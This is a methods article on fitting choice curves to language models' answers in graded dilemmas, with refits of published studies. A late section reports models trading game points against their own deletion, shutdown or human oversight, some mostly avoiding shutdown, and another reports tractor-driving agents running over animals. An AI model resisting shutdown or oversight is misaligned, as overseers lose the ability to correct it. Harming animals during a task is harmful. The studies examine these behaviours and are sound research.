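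For the running example, the bootstrap should agree with the other two methods. When the refitted intercepts and slopes are close to normally distributed, the 2.5 and 97.5 percent points of the simulated values of m match Fieller's limits. With five runs at each level, the intercepts and slopes would be far from normal, and some simulated data sets would have no finite slope.

All three intervals reflect only the variation between runs of the same prompt, not how far the 50 percent point would move if the researcher reworded the dilemma or changed the secret. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which fits logistic curves to models' moral verdicts, gets its intervals by resampling the test items instead. These intervals reflect differences between stories, so they are the right ones for a claim about secrets in general.

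### The scale of the stake

Measuring the stake in doublings assumes that equal ratios matter equally, so that going from 1 person to 2 changes the log-odds as much as going from 32 to 64. An alternative is to use N itself, so that each additional person changes the log-odds by the same amount. A logistic curve in N fitted to the running example has its 50 percent point at 11 people, outside the interval from the first fit. It fits badly, predicting 5.4 "reveal" answers at N = 1, where there was 1, and 17 at N = 8, where there were 25. This is because the example's counts were invented to follow the log scale, and which scale suits a real model is an open question.

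A power function, in which value grows as N^ρ, covers the range between the linear and log scales. It is linear when ρ = 1, and as ρ approaches zero, (N^ρ − 1)/ρ approaches the natural logarithm of N. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) estimated such exponents for money by asking nine chat models how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each amount came in its own prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. Doubling the amount raised the rating by between 1 and 29 percent, which is much closer to the log scale than to the linear one.

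Marks and Vollberg let two of the same models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, compare amounts by showing them all the amounts in one list, and the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. When the models saw their own earlier ratings but still rated one amount at a time, the average exponents were between 0.34 and 0.56. This second condition kept the answer format the same, so the change in exponents can't be due only to answering in a list.

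The models' choices were also close to linear. When offered a sure amount or a 50:50 gamble, five of the nine models took the gamble in at least 94 percent of trials where its expected value was higher and at most 10 percent where it was lower. So a researcher can't take the scale for a choice experiment from a rating experiment, even with the same model. The bounded rating scale may explain part of the difference between ratings and choices, because small sums often received ratings near the maximum, which left little room for larger sums to score higher.

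A graded dilemma matches neither setting well. Each prompt contains only one stake level, as in an isolated rating, but the answer is a choice between two things. The evidence also concerns small sums of money, not people in hospital. It is therefore best to fit both scales and report the 50 percent point under each. Adding stake levels near the switch, such as 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12, brings the two estimates closer together, because the choice of scale matters less over a narrow range.

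The way numbers are written could also put a step in the curve. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the distances between hidden states (the lists of numbers a model computes internally for each token) for different numerals in six small open models with up to 9.2 billion parameters. A formula based on the ratio of the two numerals fitted these distances well, but in every model it fitted better with an extra constant for pairs on opposite sides of 10. The effect was 4 to 13 times larger at 100 and absent at 15, where the number of digits doesn't change.

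The jump also showed up weakly in the models' outputs. When Cacioli asked the models which of two numbers was larger, five of the six had a bigger gap between the logits of the two answers if the pair straddled a boundary. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, the average gap was 8.39 for those pairs and 7.77 for pairs matched for distance on one side of a boundary. But four of the models were right at least 99.9 percent of the time, so the experiment couldn't show a jump in the answers. Altering the hidden states also changed the logits mainly at early layers and had little effect at the layers where the jump was clearest. A jump between the internal representations of 9 and 10 therefore needn't mean that the weight a model gives to patients jumps between nine and ten.

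In the running example, the boundary at 10 falls between N = 8 and N = 16. A step there would look like a steeper curve just above the 50 percent point. The researcher can test for it by adding a term to the log-odds:

b(x − m) + j·[N ≥ 10]

The bracket equals 1 when N has at least two digits and 0 otherwise, and j is the size of the step. If the stakes double at each level, j is hard to distinguish from b, so the test needs levels such as 9, 10 and 11. Writing the numbers as words is another check, since "nine" and "ten" contain no digits.

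### Logit or probit

A probit fit to the same counts also has its 50 percent point at eight people. Its slope, 1/s, is 0.81 per doubling, compared with 1.48 for the logistic curve. The logistic slope is in log-odds per doubling and the probit slope is in standard deviations of a normal distribution per doubling, so the larger number doesn't mean a steeper curve.

The factor for converting a probit slope to a logistic slope depends on which part of the curves should match. The curves are equally steep at the midpoint when the logistic slope is 1.6 times the probit slope. The two noise distributions have the same standard deviation when the factor is π/√3, or about 1.81. The ratio in the running example is 1.82, because the few stray answers at N = 1 and N = 64 flatten the probit curve. One "reveal" in 50 runs at N = 1 is more surprising under the probit fit, where the expected number is 0.4,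 than under the logistic fit, where it is 0.6.

The 50 percent points are identical here because the counts are symmetric. In less regular data they would differ slightly, since the two curves give different weight to answers in the tails. The invented counts are about twice as probable under the fitted logistic curve as under the fitted probit curve, which is far too little evidence to choose between them. Before comparing slopes from two studies, it is important to check that both used the same formula.

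### Lapses and refusals

Both curves approach 0 and 100 percent at extreme stakes, but real answers may never get there. A model may refuse a fixed share of the time, or a parser may misread some replies. A four-parameter curve allows for this:

p = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

F is the ordinary logistic or probit curve, γ is the share that "reveal" never falls below, and λ is how far short of 100 percent it stops. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, describe what happens when a researcher leaves these parameters out. They fitted a curve to six blocks of trials in which an observer tried to detect a visual stimulus. The observer had been right on all 49 trials at the strongest level. They supposed that the observer blinked on the fiftieth and guessed wrong, which lowered the share of correct answers at that level from 100 to 98 percent. This one error lowered the fitted slope from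 1.045 to 0.560 when λ was fixed at zero, but the slope was 1.062 when λ was free to vary.

A single wrong answer has this much influence because the log-likelihood includes the logarithm of the probability the curve assigns to it, which is a large negative number when that probability is close to zero. The fit can reduce this penalty only by making the whole curve shallower. More data narrow the confidence interval but don't reduce the bias. As a result, in simulations with up to 960 trials and a lapse rate of a few percent, Wichmann and Hill often found the true value outside the 95 percent interval when λ was fixed at zero.

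Fixing the lapse rate λ at a small positive value worked only when that value was within about one percentage point of the true rate. Wichmann and Hill therefore recommend estimating λ but limiting it to between 0 and 6 percent. They chose that limit for trained human observers, who rarely lapse, and in their examples guessing fixed the bottom of the curve at 50 percent. In a graded dilemma, lapses can affect both ends of the curve, and there is no particular reason to use 6 percent as the limit for a language model.

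In the running example, assuming a lapse rate of 2 percent at each end raises the fitted slope from 1.48 to about 1.73, a change larger than the slope's standard error. Both versions fit the counts well. The 50 percent point doesn't move, because the lapses are equal at the two ends. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* also uses one lapse rate for both ends, with bootstrap intervals, in an experiment on distance judgements.

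Unequal lapses do move the crossing. Setting p to one half in the four-parameter formula, with a logistic F, gives

x = m + (1/b) log[(0.5 − γ) / (0.5 − λ)]

Suppose the model refuses in 20 percent of runs at every stake level, the researcher counts refusals as "not reveal", and the other answers follow the fitted curve. Then γ = 0 and λ = 0.2, and the share of "reveal" crosses 50 percent 0.35 doublings higher, at about 10 people instead of 8. Fitting a two-parameter logistic curve to those shares does more damage. It puts the 50 percent point at 13.6 people and the slope at 0.90, because the curve has to stretch sideways to stay near a ceiling of 80 percent. Leaving out the refusals, or estimating λ without a tight limit, recovers eight people. (Whether eight or ten is closer to indifference depends on what a refusal means.)

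A wide limit has precedent. The usual range for λ in hearing tests is 0 to 10 percent, but *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin* left it unconstrained, up to about 60 percent, because some children couldn't do the task even with the largest pitch difference. However, a wide limit also lets λ absorb other kinds of error. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns that mistakes on the easiest trials may come from too narrow a range of stimuli, and it keeps the lapse parameters only when a standard model comparison supports them. A graded dilemma that stops at N = 16 can't distinguish a model that levels off at 80 percent from one that would reveal every time at N = 1,000.

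### When every answer changes at once

Language models often give the same answer in every run. Suppose the assistant reveals in 0 of 50 runs at N = 1, 2 and 4, and in 50 of 50 at every level from N = 8 up. Statisticians call this separation, and it means the slope has no maximum-likelihood estimate. With m = 2.5, the log-likelihood (without its constant) is −7.9 for b = 5, −0.7 for b = 10 and −0.005 for b = 20, and it keeps rising towards zero as the curve gets steeper. It approaches the same limit for any m between 2 and 3. Software may report a huge slope with an even larger standard error, and both depend on when the program stopped iterating.

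If the curve rises steadily, the data still show that the switch lies between 4 and 8 people. With 50 identical answers at each level, the calculation for rare answers also puts the probability of "reveal" below 5.8 percent at N = 4 and above 94.2 percent at N = 8, each with 95 percent confidence. The log-odds therefore rise by at least 5.6 over that doubling, which gives a lower limit on b with at least 90 percent confidence. Running the dilemma again at N = 5, 6 and 7 would narrow the range for the switch, but more runs at the original levels would not.

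Firth's penalty, named after the statistician David Firth, always gives a finite slope. Instead of ℓ, it maximises

ℓ + ½ log det I

where det I is the determinant of the information matrix. As the curve gets steeper, p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero at every level, the determinant shrinks with it, and its logarithm falls without limit. At some point this outweighs the small gain in likelihood. For the separated data, the effect is almost the same as adding half a "reveal" and half a "keep" at N = 4 and at N = 8. The shares there become 0.5/51 and 50.5/51, with log-odds of −4.6 and 4.6, so b is 9.2 and the 50 percent point is 5.7 people.

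The 50 percent point is the middle of the gap on the log scale, and the slope depends on the number of runs, so neither figure should be read as a measurement. With the same uniform answers, 20 runs at each level would give b = 7.4 and 500 runs would give 13.8. Firth's penalty is still valuable in a study that fits hundreds of curves automatically, because it prevents a few infinite slopes from ruining the averages, but the separated cases need a label.

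A prior distribution on the slope works in a similar way. It multiplies the likelihood by a weight for each value of b, chosen before seeing the data, so that very steep curves count for less. The prior hardly matters when the data are well spread, but when they are separated it determines how large the estimate gets. A researcher who considers slopes above 5 unlikely will then get a smaller estimate than one who allows slopes up to 20. Reporting the fit under two priors shows how much the estimate depends on this choice.

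Near-separation is harder to notice. If one of the 50 runs at N = 64 had ended in "keep", maximum likelihood would give a finite slope of about 5.2, with an ordinary-looking standard error. The slope would depend almost entirely on that one answer, given at 8 to 16 times the N where the answers switch. The observer's blink causes the same problem.

Recent studies of language models deal with this by limiting what they interpret. Marks and Vollberg interpreted their estimates of loss aversion, the extra weight given to losses, only where the choice model predicted fewer than 98 percent of the choices correctly. In their stock-trading experiment, this left one condition for one model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* flags fits in which one side is saturated or a parameter has hit its limit, and uses the worst of them only for the direction of an effect. It also notes that an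 interval that includes zero doesn't establish that an effect is absent. One of its estimates for GPT-5.4 mini is −0.03 with an interval from −0.12 to 0.09, which includes effects of a size that the study treats as substantial in other models.

### Fitting token probabilities

A token-probability readout gives a value of p at each stake level rather than counts. The logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds, so the simplest method is to calculate log(p/(1 − p)) at each level and fit a line by ordinary least squares. The line's slope is b, and it crosses zero at m.

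Fitting a straight line to the log-odds by least squares gives the extremes much more influence than a fit to counts does. Least squares gives an error of one unit of log-odds the same weight everywhere, but one unit is 23 percentage points near 50 percent and less than 0.2 points near 0.1 percent. The levels at the ends also have the most leverage on the slope of any straight line. In a fit to counts, the factor p(1 − p) counteracts this by giving the ends little weight.

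Suppose the readouts at the seven levels are 0.09, 1.8, 16.8, 50, 83.2, 98.2 and 99.91 percent. In log-odds, these are −7, −4, −1.6, 0, 1.6, 4 and 7. The regression line has a slope of 2.19 per doubling, although the log-odds change by only 1.6 per doubling around the 50 percent point. Using the same probabilities in place of the shares k/n in the likelihood formula gives a slope of 1.81. The 50 percent point is eight people with both methods because the readouts are symmetric.

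Suppose the readout at N = 64 is 99.9994 percent instead of 99.91. The regression's 50 percent point falls from 8 people to 6.7, and its slope rises to 2.72. The readout has changed by less than one answer in a thousand, at a stake eight times the original 50 percent point, and a researcher counting 50 runs would almost certainly miss it. With the likelihood formula, the 50 percent point hardly moves.

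When the readout is repeatable, the regression's standard error also doesn't measure how much the slope would vary between runs. In the symmetric example, standard software would report a slope of 2.19 with a standard error of 0.10, calculated as if the points were scattered around the line by chance. But more runs would return the same seven values and the same residuals. The residuals arise because the log-odds don't follow a straight line. They are −0.59 at N = 16 and 0.44 at N = 64, which shows a curve that is shallow in the middle and steep at the ends.

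To estimate the 50 percent point, it is often better to interpolate between the two levels on either side of it than to fit a line to all seven. A researcher who reports the slope should say which range of probabilities the line covers. Repeating the whole procedure with different wordings and with the options in both orders can give an uncertainty interval, because the results can vary with both. If the readouts also vary between runs, the researcher should average the probabilities first, then fit the line to the log-odds of those averages.

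### Checking the fit

The likelihood equations use only two totals from the data, 175 and 793, and very different counts can have the same totals. If the assistant had revealed 0, 8, 0, 25, 50, 42 and 50 times, the fit would give exactly the same m, b, standard errors and intervals. But those counts rise and fall, with eight "reveal" answers at N = 2 and none at N = 4, so no smooth rising curve describes them. The estimates don't show this, so the researcher has to compare the curve with the counts.

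The standard summary of the discrepancy is the deviance:

D = 2 Σ [k_i log(k_i / (n_i p_i)) + (n_i − k_i) log((n_i − k_i) / (n_i(1 − p_i)))]

D is zero when the curve passes through every observed share. It is 0.7 for the running example, 60 for the zigzag counts, and 32 for the logistic curve in N instead of log2 N. If the curve is correct and there is plenty of data at each level, D follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of levels minus the number of fitted parameters, here 7 − 2 = 5. Values above about 11 would then occur only 5 percent of the time.

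The chi-square distribution is a rough approximation when some answers are rare. Wichmann and Hill simulated experiments with six levels of 50 trials each. For one set of true probabilities, the chi-square test rejected about 1 percent of the data sets that should have passed. For another, it missed 60 percent of those that should have failed. They recommend simulating at least 10,000 data sets from the fitted curve, calculating D for each, and checking where the observed value falls among them.

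A deviance can also be too small. By the chi-square approximation, only about 2 percent of genuine data sets would lie as close to their curve as the running example does, which is a sign that someone made up the counts. Real data can also fit too closely if the order of the options affects the answers. Suppose half of the 50 runs at a level list "keep" first and half list "reveal" first, and the shares of "reveal" answers are 20 and 80 percent. The total number of "reveal" answers then has a variance of 8, compared with 12.5 for 50 runs that each had a 50 percent chance of "reveal". Fitting each order separately shows the order bias and gives correct error bars.

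A curve can have an acceptable deviance and still be the wrong shape. In a visual experiment with 50 trials at each of ten levels, Wichmann and Hill found a deviance of 8.34, close to the middle of the simulated distribution. But the residuals fell steadily as the predicted share rose, with a correlation of −0.61. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 simulations gave a correlation that low, so they rejected the curve. For a graded dilemma, a run of positive residuals starting at N = 16 could point to a digit boundary, while a shortfall that grows at the highest stakes suggests refusals. It is also useful to plot the residuals in the order they were collected, because a company can change a hosted model during the experiment, even though the model doesn't learn or tire between fresh conversations.

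## Two published fits, step by step

Two studies illustrate the choices described so far. In one, language models give up points in a game to avoid pain or gain pleasure. In the other, they put a price on making a user wait. Both usually fit a logistic curve to 500 answers, but the first spreads them over 10 stake levels and the second over 100.

### Points against pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) takes its design from research on animals. In one experiment, hermit crabs left a good shell after an electric shock of 17.7 volts on average, and a poor one after 15 volts, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the quality of the shell. Keeling and colleagues wanted to know whether language models do something similar with pain that exists only in the text of a prompt.

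In their prompt, the model chooses 1, 2 or 3 to earn that many points, and its goal is to maximise points. According to the prompt, choosing 3 also causes a momentary feeling of pain, rated from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The model can avoid the pain by choosing 2, which earns one point fewer. Another version replaces the rating with one of eight phrases from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Two more versions attach pleasure to option 2, so the model has to give up a point to get the pleasure.

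Keeling and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1 on nine models. In a control without pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs, so all of them could follow the rules. A program sorted the replies that contained a single digit, and the researchers read the others. They then fitted a logistic curve in which the log-odds of choosing 3 are c + bx, with x now the intensity, and took −c/b as the 50 percent point. The slopes are negative because more pain makes 3 less likely. The table shows the published slopes and counts for six models on the numeric pain scale. The 50 percent points come from refitting those counts, which reproduces the published slopes. (For Command R+, the published counts add up to 49 at some levels.)

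| Model | Slope | Times it chose 3, at intensities 1 to 10 | 50 percent point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.79 | 50, 50, 15, 0, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | −1.61 | 48, 50, 20, 11, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3.2 |
| Command R+ | −1.46 | 49, 49, 49, 50, 43, 12, 17, 5, 0, 0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.18 | 14, 15, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1-405b | −0.86 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 49, 48, 44, 32, 34 | 10.4 |
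| LLaMA 3.1-8b | −0.11 | 5, 11, 2, 6, 7, 6, 3, 2, 4, 3 | about −16 |

The other three models, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2, chose 2 in every run, even at an intensity of 1. Their answers never varied, so the data can't give a meaningful slope. The software still returned a slope of 1.27 for each model, with a p-value of 0.999 and an odds ratio anywhere from zero to infinity.

The steepest slope depends on three answers out of 500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose 3 at intensities 1 and 2, did so in 15 of 50 runs at intensity 3, and never did at intensity 4. It then chose 3 twice at intensity 5 and once at intensity 6. Without those three answers, there would be no finite slope, because an ever steeper curve could match the 15 answers at intensity 3 and come closer to the uniform answers everywhere else. The three answers look like lapses, so the slope of −2.79 is weak evidence of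 how sharply the model switches.

The curve also fits poorly. Its deviance is about 31 with 8 degrees of freedom. If the model were correct, the deviance would exceed 15.5 only 5 percent of the time, by the chi-square approximation. The curve predicts 46 choices of 3 at intensity 2, where there were 50, and 20 at intensity 3, where there were 15. The standard formula gives a 95 percent interval of 2.7 to 3.0 for the 50 percent point, but that assumes the logistic shape is right. The counts show only that the switch lies between 2 and 3.

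Three of the 50 percent points in the table lie outside the range of intensities that Keeling and colleagues tested. LLaMA 3.1-405b still chose 3 in 34 of 50 runs with the worst pain imaginable, so its 50 percent point of 10.4 is extrapolated past the end of the scale. LLaMA 3.1-8b has a statistically significant slope (p = 0.046) but chose 3 in only 49 of 500 runs. In 86 runs it chose 1, which gives fewer points than 2 and no less pain. Keeling and colleagues suggest that this small model couldn't handle the more complicated version of the game, which explains its answers better than a slight aversion to pain does.

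Keeling and colleagues avoid most of these problems by requiring more than a significant slope. They count a trade-off only if most answers switch from one option to the other within the scale. On the numeric pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ meet this condition.

For those three models, the 50 percent point is the pain rating that offsets one point in the game. It is not an exchange rate like eight people per broken confidence, because the points can't be exchanged for anything and a rating of 6 need not mean twice as much pain as a rating of 3. The crab experiment also used two kinds of shell, whereas a model in the game always gives up one point to avoid pain. If the researchers had raised that to two or five points, a model that weighs points against pain should have tolerated more pain before switching. Because they tested only a one-point loss, the results support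 only the weaker claim that the stated intensity changes these models' choices.

### The verbal scale

The phrases for pain were harder to order than the numbers. Command R+ mostly chose 3 up to "intense" pain, switched to 2 for "very intense" and "extremely intense" pain, and then chose 3 in all 49 recorded runs for "excruciating" pain. Keeling and colleagues think the model failed to register the intended order of the phrases. They mention the reversal but report a single slope of −0.55 for all eight phrases.

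A logistic curve can't fall and then rise again, so the reversal distorts both parameters. With the phrases numbered from 1 to 8, the fitted 50 percent point is about 7.2, between "extremely intense" and "excruciating". The fit predicts that the model chooses 3 in 65 percent of runs with "very intense" pain and 39 percent with "excruciating" pain, but the actual shares were 10 and 100 percent. Leaving out "excruciating" changes the slope to about −1.8 and moves the 50 percent point to 5.5, between "intense" and "very intense", where the answers actually switched.

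Keeling and colleagues report perfect separation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and give no slope. The model always chose 3 when the pain was milder than "moderate", never when it was stronger, and in 9 of 50 runs when it was "moderate". The separation is therefore not quite perfect, but with only one mixed level, the fit still has no finite slope without a correction such as Firth's penalty.

GPT-4o's answers differ greatly between the two scales. It chose 3 in 48 of 50 runs when the pain was 1 out of 10, but in only 5 of 50 when the pain was "extremely mild". The 50 percent point therefore depends on both the size of the stake and how the prompt describes it. In this case, the word "extremely" may have made the pain sound severe.

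### Refusals in the pleasure experiment

Keeling and colleagues recorded refusals separately but grouped them with options 1 and 2 for the fit, as failures to maximise points. On the verbal pleasure scale, Claude 3 Opus never chose the pleasurable option in 400 runs. It chose option 3 in 244 runs and option 1 in two, and refused in the other 154. All the refusals came at the four strongest levels of pleasure, and in one of them the model objected to endorsing addictive substances or behaviours. Coding the refusals this way produced a slope of −0.82, one of the steeper pleasure slopes they report, and they describe the model as showing graded sensitivity to pleasure.

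Leaving out the refusals would remove the slope almost entirely, since 244 of the remaining 246 answers are 3. The refusals depend on the intensity, but they show the model becoming less willing to play rather than trading points for pleasure. On the numeric scale, the same model failed to choose 3 in only 22 of 500 runs, and it chose the pleasurable option in only one of those. Its slope there, −0.33, is again no evidence about whether it trades points for pleasure. That slope corresponds to an odds ratio of exp(−0.33), or 0.72. The published table gives this value, but the article's text gives 0.44, which is the value for the verbal scale.

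### The price of an hour's wait

The points in Keeling and colleagues' game have no value outside it. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with money. Its prompt describes an assistant that makes all decisions for a user who has just arrived at an appointment. The user can get part of the price back by waiting, has nothing else planned that day, and would have access to a bathroom and snacks. The prompt then states the amount offered, in euros and cents, and the wait in minutes, and asks for "Yes" or "No". Three similar prompts concern walking, electric shocks and waiting for food.

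To estimate each price, Cedro and colleagues fixed the inconvenience, for example at 60 minutes, and offered about 100 rewards from €0.10 to €1,000, each roughly 10 percent higher than the last. They ran each offer five times on six models at temperature 1. Following Keeling and colleagues, they fitted a logistic curve to the individual answers and took the reward at which it crossed 50 percent as the price. They then refitted the curve to 2,000 bootstrap samples and reported the mean and standard deviation of the resulting prices.

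| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

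Five runs per offer can only give shares in steps of 20 percentage points, but this does little harm because the fit combines neighbouring offers. In the pain game, equally close spacing could have shown whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stray answers were isolated slips or part of a gradual change.

Two entries for Mixtral are limits of the reward range rather than measured prices, because the fitted curves never crossed 50 percent within that range. The model agreed to a late meal for almost no payment and refused the shock at every payment offered. Cedro and colleagues included both entries in their averages, using €0.10 for the meal and €1,000 for the shock. Mixtral's average price of €252.72 would therefore be about ten times higher if the largest offer had been €10,000. The average price for the shock across all six models, €192.96, also depends on the largest offer.

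Cedro and colleagues also find it reassuring that five of the six models, all except GPT-4o, gave prices of a similar order for an hour's wait and a 5-kilometre walk, which takes about an hour. But Gemini's two prices differ by a factor of 13, while GPT-4o's differ by a factor of 4. Mixtral would accept a 5-kilometre walk for €2.84 but turned down €1,000 for 10 kilometres, so its price for one distance can't be scaled up to a longer one.

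### Free offers and round numbers

Cedro and colleagues also varied the inconvenience and mapped each model's answers against both quantities. In most cases a sharp boundary separated accepted offers from rejected ones. Gemini and Llama accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1.

The maps also showed that every model rejected or undervalued offers with no inconvenience in at least one of the four scenarios. At least one model turned down €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious, and people also distrust offers that look too good. This reply may not describe what produced the answer. But if unusually good offers do seem suspicious, a higher reward could make acceptance less likely. The fit can't show such a drop because its curve can only rise with the reward.

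Acceptance also dropped at some round numbers. DeepSeek tended to reject €10, €100 and €1,000 for waiting, and Llama did the same for late food, although both accepted offers just above and below those amounts. A researcher who tested only €1, €10, €100 and €1,000 might have concluded that DeepSeek hardly ever agrees to wait. In a fit to 100 rewards, these dips flatten the curve, as lapses do, and may shift the price a little. Asking the models to reason first reduced the dips and the rejection of free offers but made the boundary noisier in all six models.

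### An interval for one wording

GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait was €5.32 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which suggests a 95 percent interval of roughly €4.70 to €5.90. The price was €2.49 when the prompt had the user ask for help in the first person instead of describing the user in the third person. The table compares prompts like these for all six models. The figure after ± in the second column is the bootstrap standard deviation.

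| Model | Original | First person | Reasoning first | French | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 ± 0.0 | €1.19 | under €0.10 | €0.37 | €0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 ± 0.0 | €0.92 | €0.92 | €6.14 | €1.72 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 ± 0.1 | €4.41 | €1.51 | €3.95 | €2.59 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 ± 0.3 | €2.49 | €3.23 | €7.40 | €10.88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 ± 0.9 | €2.93 | €0.55 | €90.32 | over €1,000 |
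| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 ± 0.7 | €6.74 | €10.50 | €16.34 | €29.99 |

The bootstrap doesn't cover these differences, because it reflects only the variation between runs of one prompt. With ten times as many runs, GPT-4o's standard deviation would fall to about 0.1, and the price for the first-person version would still be €2.49.

Some of the other variations legitimately change the situation. A user may lose more by missing a lawyer than by missing a hairdresser, and GPT-4o's price was €8.90 for the lawyer and €6.88 for the hairdresser. The language of the prompt is harder to justify as a reason for a different price. Cedro and colleagues considered whether models infer a local cost of living from it, but the pattern of prices didn't support this. They also found an offer that Gemini accepted or rejected depending on a single space in the prompt, even at temperature 0.

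These results do support comparing two models when the gap between their prices is larger than the effect of wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price was more than five times Gemini's in every version of the waiting prompt. The order of GPT-4o and Mixtral changes between versions, so their order under the original prompt means little.

### Newer models

Later studies adapted both designs, but none ran the original prompts on a newer commercial model, so they can't show cleanly how the results have changed. Bianco and Shiller (2026) came closest to a replication in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*. They ran Keeling and colleagues' prompts on Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model from 2024, with 50 runs per level at a temperature of 1. They excluded replies that didn't contain a single clear digit instead of counting them as a choice. Gemma almost always avoided the pain, whatever its intensity, much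 as Gemini 1.5 Pro had.

Gemma's choice curve for pain is therefore nearly flat, yet Bianco and Shiller could recover the stated intensity from the model's internal activations. A flat curve does not prove that a model fails to distinguish mild from severe pain, because the activations may encode the difference without it affecting the answer.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced pain with outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as deletion, shutdown, human oversight or a loss of computing capacity. A sixth version offered free time as a reward. They tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 50 runs at each severity from 0 to 10. Of the 48 combinations of model and outcome, 23 had a significant slope. The paper reports that 15 of those also had a 50 percent point within the scale, but its table lists 16.

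| Model | Outcome | Slope | 50 percent point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Deletion | −0.95 | 3.89 |
| GPT-4o | Shutdown | −0.40 | −5.56 |
| GPT-5 | Deletion | −0.37 | 4.14 |
| GPT-5 | Shutdown | −0.29 | 12.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Deletion | −4.61 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Deletion | −4.63 | 4.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shutdown | −1.17 | 2.99 |

For deletion, the 50 percent point is nearly the same for GPT-4o and GPT-5, but GPT-5's slope is much shallower. For shutdown, the two 50 percent points lie outside the scale, on opposite sides, because GPT-4o mostly avoided shutdown at every severity and GPT-5 mostly accepted it.

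The two Claude results for deletion come from separated data, which is why the 50 percent points fall exactly halfway between levels. Claude Opus 4.1 switched between severities 0 and 1, so it avoided any deletion and its answers don't provide a rate of exchange. The program assigned a p-value of zero whenever it detected perfect separation, so these p-values don't come from a test.

Answers can be irregular even when there is a significant slope within the scale. For human oversight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a slope of −0.43 and a 50 percent point of 3.83. But the share of runs in which it chose 3 ranged from 0 to 100 percent without falling steadily, and Mikaelson and colleagues class the pattern as unstable. They give the same label to 22 of the 48 combinations. Only five show a coherent trade-off by their stricter criteria, which also require the change to be large and orderly enough.

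*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), from the same Antwerp group as *Cash or Comfort?*, tested the 60-minute wait again on five newer models. The researchers told the model which of 193 countries the user came from and offered between $1 and $25 in steps of 50 cents. They used three wordings and ran each offer five times at a temperature of 0. Runs at that temperature should mostly repeat the same answer, so they add much less information than five runs at a temperature of 1.

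Claude Haiku 4.5's average price across the wordings was $13.10 for users in African countries and $20.70 for users in European ones. The corresponding figures were $4.60 and $8.80 for GPT-5.4 mini, and $2.30 and $6.60 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. As in 2025, Claude's prices were the highest among these three companies' models and DeepSeek's were the lowest. The amounts are not comparable with the earlier ones because the currency, the prompt and the type of model all changed. In addition, He and colleagues recorded any price above $25 as $25, which would have hidden Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earlier price of €29.99 in Dutch.

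Some of the newer models were still very sensitive to wording. Mistral Large 3's average prices ranged from about $9 to $18 across continents under two of the wordings, but under the third its price was $25 for every country. For GPT-5.4 mini, the standard deviation across wordings was about as large as the average price. GLM-5.2 was much steadier, with a standard deviation of at most $0.80 on any continent. Its prices also followed average income closely, with an R² of 0.84 across 113 countries (an R² of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Unlike a bootstrap interval, a correlation with something outside the experiment is evidence that a price reflects more than the phrasing of the prompt.

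Instructions about the task can matter more than the stake. In *HarvestBench* (2026), Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues had models drive tractors and use extra fuel to avoid animals. Four of six models responded to changes in how much fuel this took. With a request to act morally in the briefing, five of the six reasoning models ran over fewer than 6 percent of the animals. Without that request, all six ran over more than 84 percent. When the moral briefing also included four lines about how the tractor works, the share of animals Claude Sonnet 5 ran over rose from 3 to 18 percent, while an equally long block of irrelevant text made no difference.

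## How sampling temperature moves the curve

The temperature T divides every logit. If the whole answer is one token, "reveal" or "keep", changing T makes the choice curve steeper or shallower but doesn't move the 50 percent point. Two studies of the same model and prompt can therefore report slopes that differ by a factor of two if one used T = 0.5 and the other T = 1. But the 50 percent point can move with temperature in other cases, for instance if the model writes out its reasoning first or the researcher counts refusals as one of the choices.

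### One token and two options

Let z_R and z_K be the logits of "reveal" and "keep". Softmax makes their probabilities proportional to exp(z_R/T) and exp(z_K/T), and everything else cancels from the log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = (z_R − z_K) / T

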